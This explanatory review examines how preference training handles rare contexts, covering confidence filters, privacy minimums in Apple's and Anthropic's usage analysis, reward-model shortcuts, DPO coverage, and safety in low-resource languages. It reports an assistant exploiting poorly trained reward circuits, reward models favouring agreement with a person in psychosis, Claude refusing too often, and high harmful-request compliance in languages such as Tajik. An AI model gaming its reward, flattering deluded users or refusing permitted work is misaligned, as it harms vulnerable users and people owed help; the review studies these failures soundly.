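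*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that on hard prompts the filter mainly increases the average penalty for wrong answers. Discarding groups in which every answer is wrong removes many wrong answers with a penalty of zero, so the average penalty for the remaining wrong answers rises. The rare correct answers get almost no extra weight.

One remedy is to make more attempts on hard prompts, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes. This can take a lot of compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 attempts to give 95% of the signal that a very large group would, while one with a 5% success rate needs 69.

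A skipped prompt can return later in training, unlike a pair removed from a preference dataset. In *ReNCE* (2026), prompts that are too hard at first can return once the model improves, although the method permanently removes prompts the model solves more than 80% of the time. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) saves computing time by predicting each prompt's difficulty before the model attempts it and keeping only those of intermediate difficulty. If the predictor is wrong about an unusual prompt, the model may never attempt it.

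### Testing a filter on the cases it discards

Most evaluations of confidence filters use ordinary test data, in which the kinds of cases a filter removes may be rare. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. The study used preference data from people in seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa, and a general reward model that agreed with only 58.6% of those people's choices.

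For each country, they trained versions of this model on the local pairs and tested them first on all of the country's test pairs, then on only the country-specific ones. They identify a pair as country-specific when the general model's prediction differs from the label.

One version gave less weight to pairs that the general model contradicted:

weight = the smaller of 1 and e^(reward gap / β)

A pair with a positive gap gets full weight. If β is 1, a gap of −1 reduces the weight to 0.37 and a gap of −3 reduces it to 0.05. This weighting is a soft confidence filter, although Oh and colleagues designed it to limit extreme preferences.

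| Training data | Accuracy on all test pairs | Accuracy on country-specific pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All local pairs, equal weight | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| All local pairs, less weight if contradicted | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Only contradicted pairs, equal weight | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Only contradicted pairs, less weight if strongly contradicted | 62.7% | 40.6% |

Reducing the weight of contradicted pairs lowered the score by one percentage point on the full test and by nine points on the country-specific pairs. A developer who looked only at the full test would have seen almost no harm. Training only on contradicted pairs greatly improved the score on the country-specific pairs but greatly reduced it on the full test. The last version did better than equal weighting on both tests, so the conflict between them is avoidable.

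Higher accuracy on the country-specific pairs is not always better, because a disagreement between a general model and a local annotator may reflect a real cultural difference or an annotator's mistake. Oh and colleagues warn that a very high score can indicate a biased model. Their experiment concerns groups of people rather than rare situations, and it did not include a version trained only on the pairs that the general model confirmed, as a strict confidence filter would require.

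## Privacy minimums in usage data

A privacy minimum hides a group so small that a summary of what its members did could reveal who they are. Agreement cutoffs and confidence filters, by contrast, drop examples because the labels may be unreliable. For example, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from 100 users. Such privacy rules protect people, but they also limit what a developer can learn about rare uses of its product.

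### Noisy answers from Apple devices

In April 2025, Apple described how it studies the use of Genmoji, custom emoji that people create by typing a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions, and MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) notes that this focus on privacy has made it hard for the company to collect enough training data.

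Apple polls the devices of people who have agreed to share analytics to find out whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them. A device may report accurately, or it may randomly report a different fragment or no match. No single report is reliable, but a popular fragment gets more reports than chance would produce. Apple sets the amount of randomness so that hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it.

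A simplified case shows where a figure in the hundreds comes from. Suppose Apple polls a million devices, and each device that has not seen a fragment has a 1% chance of a false yes. The expected number of false reports is 10,000, with a standard deviation of:

√(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.5

If Apple accepts a fragment only when its count is three standard deviations above 10,000, the cutoff is about 10,300. Assuming that every device that has seen the fragment sends a yes, the fragment needs about 300 true users for its expected count to reach the cutoff, and even then it falls short by chance about half the time. A fragment with 500 users passes about 97% of the time, and one with 100 users about 2% of the time.

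The real number is probably higher. In the simplified case, a "no" proves that the device has not seen the fragment, so a private system must also make some devices that have seen it answer "no". If devices that have seen the fragment say "yes" only half the time, about 610 of them are needed. Apple would also need a stricter cutoff if it tested many fragments, because at three standard deviations about 13 in every 10,000 unused fragments would pass by chance.

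Polling more devices can reveal terms used by a smaller share of people. With 100 million devices, the standard deviation rises to about 995, so a term needs about 3,000 users to be detected, instead of 300. But that is only 0.003% of the larger group, compared with 0.03% of the smaller one. A term used by 0.01% of people would usually go undetected in the smaller poll but would stand out by about ten standard deviations in the larger one. A term that only 50 people use would go undetected in both.

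### Why the guarantee hides small groups

Apple's method uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, define it for a collection of conversations. For any possible result, and whether one conversation is added or removed:

P(result from one collection) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the other) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero, applying the rule k times shows that k conversations can multiply the chance of a result by at most e^(kε).

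Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of reporting a topic that nobody has raised, and ε is 0.1. Ten conversations on the topic can raise that chance to at most 0.27%, and fifty to at most 15%. At seventy, the limit passes 100% and no longer restricts anything. A system with this guarantee therefore cannot reliably report a topic raised in only ten conversations, however good its software is.

### Votes for synthetic emails

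Polling for fragments doesn't work well for whole emails, so Apple uses a different method to improve features such as email summaries. A language model writes many synthetic messages on various topics without using users' emails. Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as its topic, language and length, and sends these embeddings to a small number of participating devices. Each device chooses the one closest to a small sample of recent emails. Apple learns, with noise added, which synthetic messages the devices chose most often overall.

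The messages selected most often can become training or test data. Apple can also write variations of them for another round, for example by changing an invitation to play tennis into one to play soccer. By design, this concentrates the data on common topics.

A rare email can also count as a vote for something else. If none of the synthetic messages resembles an email from a frightened relative, the device still votes for the closest one, which might be about family plans. The final ranking would then show slightly more interest in family plans and leave out the fear.

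### Clio and Anthropic Insights

Anthropic's tool for studying conversations with Claude was called Clio until August 2026, when the company renamed it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
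3. The system discards clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. Claude writes a name and a short description for each remaining cluster.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private information.

Anthropic's announcement *Clio* (2024) explains that a low-frequency topic might be specific to an individual. The minimums apply to accounts as well as conversations because one person could have hundreds of conversations about the same thing.

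Public figures for the minimum are vague. Simon Willison's blog post *Clio* reports a goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster, while Tamkin and colleagues assume 100 conversations per cluster in a cost estimate. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, each from a different user, a minimum of 1,000 would hide any cluster with less than 0.4% of the conversations, and a minimum of 100 would hide any with less than 0.04%. A context that makes up 0.01% of conversations would appear in about 25 of them, too few to meet either minimum.

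A larger sample would help, as it does with Apple's polls. Ten million conversations would contain about 1,000 from that context. Tamkin and colleagues give a price of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so processing all ten million would cost about $4,900, plus the cost of checking the results.

Even a large enough sample may not help if the rare context falls within a common topic. Suppose again that 2% of complaints about neighbours come from people in psychosis, and that all the complaints form one cluster. To name the cluster, Claude reads a random sample of 50 summaries. There is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none of them comes from this group. If one does, it will probably not affect the name, because Claude is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two. The conversations would then be counted in the cluster, but analysts would not know that they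 came from people in psychosis.

### The 2026 pilot and the plan for higher minimums

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the results of a pilot with three outside groups: a Stanford language technology laboratory, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations and received only cluster descriptions and counts. These were enough for the Stanford group to find that people brought consequential work to Claude in over half of conversations, more than earlier research had suggested.

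Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that company staff read every open-ended cluster description and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. The appendix does not give the share of conversations that the automatic minimums hid. It also says that Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release separately, so a rare topic can still be counted under a broader label.

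A minimum doesn't always hide a rare answer when a question has fixed options. In the appendix's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so anyone can work out that the remaining conversation shows high frustration. Anthropic considers this a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

Before the release, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies but has not said by how much. If a minimum rose from 100 users to 500, the smallest visible share of a 250,000-conversation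 sample would rise from 0.04% to 0.2%.

Anthropic also plans to change how Claude writes the descriptions so that they are less likely to repeat such phrases. This addresses the problem more directly and does not require hiding any topics. But the company calls higher minimums the most effective remedy, and they would also protect against descriptions that reveal something in another way.

### The case for privacy minimums

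A rare cluster can identify people even if it contains no names. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15. Their appendix gives the example of narrowing a cluster down to twenty identifiable people who have asked for advice on ending a romantic relationship. This could harm them, whereas narrowing a cluster down to twenty people who like swimming would matter much less.

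Removing names and addresses first is not enough to protect privacy. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the originals and about 1.5% of Claude's summaries. Their automated check found none in the cluster descriptions the system then produced. The minimums were one of several protections, so this test does not show how much they contributed.

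Minimums alone do not guarantee privacy. Using invented medical conversations, Annamalai and colleagues extracted private facts from a local copy of Clio that had a minimum cluster size. They argue that the Imperial College test did not rule out their kind of attack. Anthropic considers such interference possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues see more promise in formal guarantees, but warn that the resulting loss of detail often affects outliers and underrepresented groups most.

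*Urania*, from Google, shows how large that loss can be. Liu and colleagues built a version of Clio with differential privacy and ran it on a public collection of conversations. They then measured how many of the non-private version's topics the private version also found.

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | Topics also found |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | no limit | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 72% |
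| Low | 8 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. Between the first two private settings, the count fell by 11%, but the share of topics found fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect the method systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they could not determine which from their evaluation. The losses may therefore include common topics as well as rare ones.

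Testing the summaries would not have revealed the loss of topics. When a language model compared the two versions' summaries of sampled conversations, it chose the private version 64% of the time at the high setting, where 92% of the topics had disappeared. It also gave both versions very low quality scores, so this result is not strong evidence that the private summaries were good.

Better methods could probably recover some of the lost topics. At the high setting, the total ε is at least 4, and a guarantee that loose does not by itself rule out finding a topic with only a few conversations. Liu and colleagues blame the losses mainly on their clustering algorithm, which placed some cluster centres so badly that no conversations were assigned to them. Choosing the summary keywords differently raised coverage at the low setting from 46% to 59%.

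### From hidden clusters to missing training data

A privacy minimum limits what analysts see. It does not by itself add conversations to the training data or remove them. If a user has let Anthropic train on their conversations, a conversation can enter the training data even if Anthropic Insights drops its cluster because it falls below the minimum.

The link to training is indirect. In an interview that Willison quotes, a member of the Clio team says Anthropic looks for clusters in which Claude refuses too often. The company then hires people to write new examples on those topics and generates synthetic ones, without using the original conversations. If too few people raise a topic for its cluster to appear, this process cannot start, so the topic is less likely to get targeted data. This last point is an inference, as no published study appears to have traced an assistant's poor answers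 to a topic hidden by a privacy minimum.

In Apple's email method, the ranking directly determines which synthetic messages go on to the next stage, so a topic that few devices select is likely to be missing from the resulting data. Apple could still write messages on rare topics without asking any devices, since the messages are invented.

### What safety teams and others can see

Tamkin and colleagues state that when Anthropic runs Clio for safety work, it does not use the minimums or the final privacy check, and staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that safety work uses a different version of Clio and that only a small number of authorised staff can see the results.

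Safety staff can also select conversations before clustering them. Ahead of the 2024 US elections, they had Claude pick out conversations related to politics and voting, then ran Clio only on those. The same approach could make a much rarer context visible, although selection mistakes would matter more. A context that makes up 0.01% of a million conversations appears in about 100 of them. If Claude found all 100 but also wrongly selected one in every thousand of the others, it would return about 1,100 conversations, and 9% of them would belong to the context. Clustering could then help separate those from the rest.

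These runs mainly look for misuse, and believing that the neighbours are listening does not break any rules. One prompt that Tamkin and colleagues used rates how concerning conversations are from 1 to 5, with possible self-harm at 4, but it does not mention delusions. They also warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare but consequential behaviour because it looks for patterns across many conversations, which it still does without the minimums.

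Developers have other ways to learn about rare needs. They can train a classifier to detect one kind of conversation and report only a total. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania shows that a company can measure a very rare context without publishing anything about a small group. Users can report bad answers, and clinicians can describe situations they see in their work.

Invented test cases don't need user data, so no privacy minimum applies to them. Anthropic is offering $5 million in grants to independent researchers, partly to build open-source tests of how models affect users' wellbeing. A researcher can write a hundred conversations with a person in psychosis even if no analyst has seen a cluster of such conversations. But someone has to think of the situation first, and Anthropic built Clio partly to find situations nobody had thought of.

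## What a model does where it has no labels

In a context without labels, an assistant's answer depends mainly on the habits the model picked up in pretraining (the first stage of training, on ordinary text), the features the rare context shares with common ones, and the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. Training on written principles can also influence answers in such contexts. The resulting answers are often perfectly good.

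### Habits from pretraining

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it has leanings before it sees any preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom.

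To rule out differences in the preference data as the cause, the team trained its own reward models on both base models with identical data. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Reducing it substantially seemed to require about 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even that did not close the gap between these models and others built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed clearly, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

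Some public preference datasets have only about 10,000 pairs in total, and an unsupervised context has none of its own to counter habits inherited from pretraining. But the study's one-word answers about values are very different from a conversation with a frightened person, and the team's own reward models were small. Pretraining text includes both clinical guidance and forum posts that feed delusions, so an inherited habit could be good or bad in a crisis, and the study doesn't show which.

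### The pull of the starting model

The penalty in reinforcement learning preserves some of the starting model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is good or bad. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use the standard formula for the ideal result:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β (beta) is the strength of the penalty, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose an assistant is replying to a person who believes the neighbours are listening. It starts with a 75% chance of gently questioning the belief and a 25% chance of going along with it. The reward model wrongly scores going along 2 points higher.

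| Penalty strength β | Chance of going along after training |
|---|---|
| 4 | 35% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 95% |

A strong penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward and the benefit of a correct one equally. If the reward model scored both replies equally, the chance would stay at 25% whatever the penalty.

The penalty works directly only on prompts that the developer uses at this stage. If these include no crisis prompts, nothing measures how far the assistant's crisis replies have changed. Those replies can still shift, because training on other prompts adjusts the same weights.

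### One shared feature

A common context can determine a reward model's scores in a rare one. For example, suppose a reward model compares replies only by whether they agree with the user. The reward gap is the agreeing reply's score minus the questioning reply's score. In ordinary chats, people prefer the agreeing reply 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2. In a rare crisis, the right gap is −2, so the agreeing reply should win only 12% of the time.

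With no crisis labels, training sets the gap to 2. The feature cannot tell the two contexts apart, so the crisis inherits the 88%.

Now suppose the developer removes the filter that was dropping crisis labels, and correct ones make up 1% of the data. The model still has only one gap for both contexts, and the training error is smallest when its prediction matches the overall average:

0.99 × 88.1% + 0.01 × 11.9% = 87.3%

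This corresponds to a gap of about 1.93, so the crisis labels have changed almost nothing.

| Crisis labels in the data | Reward gap in both contexts | Predicted preference for agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.00 | 88% |
| 1% | 1.93 | 87% |
| 10% | 1.42 | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

Even if half of the data came from crises, the model would only end up with no preference, and it would then be wrong in ordinary chats too.

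Removing the filter is therefore not enough, because the model must also be able to tell the contexts apart. Suppose it has a second feature, c, which is 1 in a crisis and 0 otherwise:

reward gap = w + v × c

Training can now set w to 2 and v to −4, which gives the right gap in both contexts. If crises supply 400 of 40,000 labels, the standard error of the estimated crisis gap is about 0.15. With ten crisis labels, it is about 1. With four, there is a 60% chance that all of them favour the questioning reply. The labels alone would then push the gap towards minus infinity, and the result would depend on when training stops and how the developer limits the weights.

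The second feature doesn't help without labels either. If c is zero in every training pair, the data contain no information about v, which may keep its starting value. Real models probably fall between these cases, with some internal sign of a crisis that is weak compared with the signs of agreement. If c were only 0.1 in a crisis, v would have to reach −40, and a short training run might not move it that far.

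### Shortcuts in real reward models

Reward models do learn such features, which Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call shortcuts in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. Shortcuts are traits, such as length, tone or agreement with the user, that often accompany the preferred answer in training but do not make it better. On the RM-Bench benchmark, the researchers found that an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and agreement.

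Their method, PRISM, measures several such traits in the training answers, partly by having GPT-4o rate them. It then penalises the reward model when its scores correlate with those traits. This brought the correlations with length, tone and agreement close to zero. PRISM also had the highest average accuracy of 13 reward models on RM-Bench, at 71.0%.

At the benchmark's hardest level, however, PRISM scored 46.9%, and nine of the other twelve models also scored below 50%. Guessing would score 50%, so these models chose the worse answer more often than the better one. Misleading cues apparently still influenced their choices more than the content did.

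Completely removing one shortcut may not produce the right preference. In the worked example, removing all influence of agreement would reduce the gap to zero and improve the prediction for a crisis from 88% to 50%, but the reward model would still not favour the questioning reply.

Wording alone can also change a reward model's choice. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reworded pairs of replies without changing their meaning until the model reversed its preference. In one example, someone says they feel better when drunk. The model first preferred a reply suggesting breathing exercises, but after the rewording it preferred one that welcomed the drinking. The paper searched for wording that would cause a reversal, so the example shows that reversals can happen but not how often they do.

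### Do reward models respond to the context?

The remedy in the worked example requires a reward model that changes its preference when the situation changes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested a mild version of this ability. For each question, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then four prompts that each suited one of the answers. For example, a short, formal answer suits a request for a definition of armed robbery for legal documents, while a long, casual one suits a request for help explaining the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop. The four answers stay the same, so a reward model has to use the prompt to choose between them.

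Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best chose the suitable answer in 70.0% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. When the models had to pick from four answers, the best result was 49.3%, against 25% for guessing. Current reward models therefore use the context to some extent but often miss it, even when the prompt states it openly. A person in psychosis may give much subtler clues.

The benchmark is a poor guide to rare situations, partly because of how its prompts were filtered. Zhou and Li began with 5,551 prompts. They removed any that were not in English or that contained "you are", "you're" or "imagine", which they treated as signs of role-play instructions. That rule would also remove a message such as "you're not listening to me". Deleting duplicates left 3,371 prompts, and further quality checks left 1,097.

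| Subject | Prompts before the final checks | Prompts in the benchmark | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 849 | 397 | 47% |
| Writing | 605 | 253 | 42% |
| Reasoning | 536 | 225 | 42% |
| Safety | 1,381 | 222 | 16% |

The safety prompts are harmless requests that look worrying. Zhou and Li dropped any prompt that had a standard refusal among its answers, and this probably explains much of the difference. The benchmark therefore leaves out cases in which models disagree about whether to help. It also uses synthetic text and varies only style, so most mistakes would make an answer too formal or too long rather than dangerous.

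### A proposal about rare-preference circuits

The worked example assumes that a reward model treats rare and common contexts too much alike. Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes nearly the opposite, that reward models develop separate circuits (groups of internal units that work together) for rare preferences. In this view, these circuits get little training, so their scores are unreliable, and an assistant in training can learn to exploit them.

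Liu gives a bound on the error in rare cases:

error in rare cases ≤ error in common cases + C × √(m × log(1/δ)) / √N + β × difference between the circuits

Here m is the number of rare-case circuits, N is the number of rare training examples, and C is a constant. The bound holds with a probability set by δ, and β is a weight on the last term, not the penalty strength from earlier. Quadrupling N would halve the middle term. With no examples the bound is infinite, so it does not describe an unsupervised context.

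In the proposed remedy, the developer first looks for units that are more active on rare inputs, then changes their activity to check whether they affect the score. Next, the developer generates examples that activate the weakest circuits, gradually gives rare cases more weight, and combines several reward models.

Liu's paper contains no experiments and no proof of the bound. It builds on earlier research into how language models process rare words, but a rare situation can be described entirely in common words, as in "The neighbours are listening to me."

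The two explanations predict different failures. If contexts share too many features, the reward model should be consistently wrong in a crisis. If the crisis has its own poorly trained circuit, the scores should be erratic, and even a modest number of labels might help a lot. A researcher could compare the two by scoring many versions of the same crisis conversation, but would have to account for the effects of wording.

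### Missing answers and missing situations

Theoretical work on preference training is often about whether the data have enough coverage, which usually means whether they include the answers a trained model might give to a prompt. Coverage of situations is a separate matter, and results about one kind of coverage can be misleading when applied to the other.

Song and colleagues measure coverage of answers with a ratio:

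(probability of an answer after training) / (probability of that answer from the starting model)

If training raises an answer's probability from 1% to 30%, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 30. If the starting model never gives an answer but the trained model does, the ratio is infinite. Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below a fixed limit for every model training could produce, while local coverage requires this only for models that stay close to the starting model.

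Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage. As a simplified example, suppose the starting model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives answer C. The preference data compare only A and B, and people like them equally. DPO's training error depends on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other, so a model that gives A and B 50% each has the same error as one that gives them 5% each and C 90%, even if C is a terrible answer. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail even when the rewards it implies for A and B are almost exactly right.

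Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling new answers from the assistant during training and applying the penalty to them. An assistant that started to give answer C would receive a very large penalty. The guarantee holds only if the reward model is accurate on average on the starting model's answers and its scores stay within fixed bounds.

Song and colleagues also extended DPO with a penalty on newly sampled answers. The penalty needs no new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and kept the model closer to its starting point.

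Data that cover every answer do not guarantee a good result either. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO's result can depend on how often the data compare each pair of answers. In the paper's example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the starting model gives each with probability 1/3. The model has only one adjustable number, θ, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. It can therefore make the first answer more likely than the third only by making the second, which is the best, less likely.

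If every comparison is between the first and third answers, DPO correctly learns that the first is better, but it also implies that the first beats the second 88% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO raises the best answer. It lowers that answer once comparisons of the first and third are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. A filter that kept 80% of those comparisons and 20% of the rest would be enough to cause this, even if every label were perfectly reliable.

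Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, so they are much less constrained. But they still cannot set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently, so Gopalan and colleagues expect the problem to occur in practice.

Neither analysis covers situations missing from the data. Song and colleagues assume that training and test prompts come from the same distribution, and their coverage ratio applies only to prompts that can occur in that distribution. Suppose a dataset contains messages from people who believe their neighbours are listening to them, but every reply goes along with the belief. Sampling new replies might produce one that questions it, and a good reward model could then score that reply highly. If the dataset contains no such messages, sampling still produces new replies, but the reward model scores them by what it learned from other situations. If it wrongly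 scores going along 2 points higher and the penalty strength is 1, reinforcement learning would raise the chance of going along from 25% to 71%, so using crisis prompts at that stage would be worse than leaving them out.

### Transfer to new answers and subjects

A model can also learn to favor a good answer that has no labels if it shares features with labeled answers. In a simulation, Song and colleagues gave each of 100 possible answers 16 numerical features and generated 10,000 preference pairs from only 50 of the answers. The best answer was not among those 50, but both DPO and reinforcement learning made it more likely. They could do this because reward depended on the features in the same way for every answer, and the 50 answers varied enough to show the effect of each feature. In a second simulation, without shared features, DPO raised the average probability of answers missing from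 the data even though it had no information about their quality.

The same reasoning should apply to situations, although the simulations did not test that. If a rare situation combines familiar features in a new way, labels from other situations can determine the right reward. They cannot do so in the worked example, because the crisis feature never appears in training.

Gopalan and colleagues tested transfer between subjects in a real model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the general conversations in UltraFeedback, then tested it on academic questions with ten options each. Accuracy across all subjects rose from 25.4% to 27.1%, which looks like a small but successful transfer. The results for individual subjects were much more mixed:

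| Subject | Before training | After DPO | After the modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 10.2% | 17.8% | 32.2% |
| Business | 13.2% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Mathematics | 11.8% | 16.5% | 22.3% |
| Law | 27.3% | 23.6% | 34.5% |
| History | 38.1% | 32.6% | 47.4% |
| Biology | 55.9% | 52.4% | 75.1% |

DPO raised the model's scores in five of the ten subjects with published results and lowered them in the other five. All five that improved had started below 25%, and three had started close to the 10% expected from guessing, so some of the gains may come from learning to answer in the expected format. The losses were all in subjects where the model had started with higher scores.

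The modified method, which Gopalan and colleagues call AuxDPO, adds adjustable numbers to the training process so that fitting the comparisons doesn't require distorting the assistant. With the same preference data, it improved results in all ten subjects. A model's behaviour where it has no labels therefore depends on the training method as well as on what the data leave out.

### Safety training in languages with little data

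Some of the clearest measurements of how models behave outside the contexts that training covers well come from comparing languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) measured how often one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, complied with harmful requests. The rate was 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. In the languages where the model did worst, its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests were hard to separate, so it had little basis for refusing only the harmful ones.

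The order does not follow the number of speakers, since Yoruba has many more than Belarusian. A context can be rare in a developer's data without being rare in the world. Belarusian may benefit from its similarity to Russian, which has far more text. Tajik is close to Persian but uses a different alphabet, and the similarity evidently did not prevent a poor result. These figures come from one model and an automatic judge, which may be less accurate in some of the languages.

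Safety training usually has some effect in other languages, but a weaker one. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and concludes that safety training in English does not transfer reliably. It also describes experiments in which fine-tuning a model on harmless data in a new language weakened its safety training.

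These studies do not isolate the effect of missing preference labels. Low-resource languages also have little pretraining text, and Lemofouet and colleagues list both shortages among the causes. English has plenty of text about psychosis, so a model will probably interpret messages from an English speaker in crisis much better than it interprets messages in Tajik. The language results may therefore overstate the loss in a rare English-language context.

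The failure in the crisis also differs from the one in the worked example. A request for help with a crime usually deserves a refusal in every language, so the model in that example should carry over what it learned in English, but it does not connect the languages closely enough. In the crisis, the reward model treats two contexts as similar even though they need different answers.

This may be why methods that strengthen the connection between languages often work. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a safety classifier that was trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages and also worked in languages it had not been trained on. Training a model to represent the same meaning similarly across languages improved safety without labelled answers in the target languages. Translating text into English before checking it for toxicity usually worked better than using a multilingual classifier.

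Transfer success can vary widely between models. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), researchers trained two models only on high-resource languages, then tested them with harmful requests in multiple languages. On one test, attacks succeeded 1.16% of the time against Gemma 2 9B and 5.88% of the time against Qwen3 8B. On another, they succeeded 23.39% of the time against Qwen3 8B. These rates measure how safe the models were after training, not how much of that safety came from transfer.

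### When extrapolation is harmless

Extrapolation is harmless when the rare context calls for the same preference as the common ones. A question about an obscure phone tariff needs a clear and accurate explanation, just like a question about an ordinary bill. If the correct reward gap is 2 in both cases, a reward model trained only on questions about ordinary bills will also be correct on the tariff question.

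In that case extrapolation can even be better than relying on a few labels. Suppose a developer collects four labels on the obscure tariff, each with an 88% chance of favouring the better answer. The four labels together have a 7% chance of splitting evenly or favouring the worse answer. The gap from ordinary bills is based on thousands of labels and carries almost no such risk. This is another reason to pool small groups with larger ones instead of estimating each separately.

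Extrapolation can also be harmless when the reward model has no strong preference and the starting model already behaves well, because the penalty then preserves the good behaviour. Some mistakes also do little harm because the user can catch them. A person who asks for an unusual spreadsheet formula can see that it fails and ask again, but a person in psychosis may be unable to recognise that the assistant's agreement is a mistake.

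## Patients left out of clinical trials

Doctors often treat people whom clinical trials left out. A trial usually compares a treatment with an alternative, such as a placebo, and its main result is an average over the people who took part. External validity is the extent to which that result holds for other patients.

Patients can be missing from trials because their disease is so rare that researchers can't find enough people, much as a rare context may have too few examples to reach a minimum. Eligibility rules can also exclude patients from trials of their disease, much as an agreement cutoff can remove examples from a context that has plenty.

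### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 30% of patients with a disease improve without a new drug, and researchers hope that 50% will improve with it. They divide patients at random into two equal groups, called arms. A standard approximation for the number of patients in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The two rates of improvement are p₁ and p₂. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90.2, so the trial needs 91 patients per arm and 182 in total.

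*A systematic literature review of evidence-based clinical practice for rare diseases* (Rath, Salamon and colleagues, 2017) estimates that a disease affecting one person in 100,000 has about 5,000 potential trial participants in the European Union.

| Patients who improve, without and with the drug | Patients needed | Share of the 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 42 | 0.8% |
| 30% and 50% | 182 | 3.6% |
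| 30% and 40% | 706 | 14% |
| 30% and 35% | 2,744 | 55% |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, so a disease this rare has enough patients to test a drug with a large effect but barely enough to test one with a small effect. Rath and colleagues argue that most rare diseases have enough patients for large trials if countries work together. A country of 10 million people would have only about 100 patients, enough for the first row of the table. A disease affecting one person in 10 million would have only about 50 patients even across the whole EU.

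Researchers also have to find the patients. Most countries record diagnoses with an international coding system that has specific codes for only about 500 of roughly 6,000 rare diseases, so a search of medical records can easily miss people. Suppose that half of the 5,000 patients have a correct diagnosis on record, half of those meet the eligibility rules, and a tenth of the eligible patients agree to take part and can travel. That leaves 125 patients, too few for the 182-person trial.

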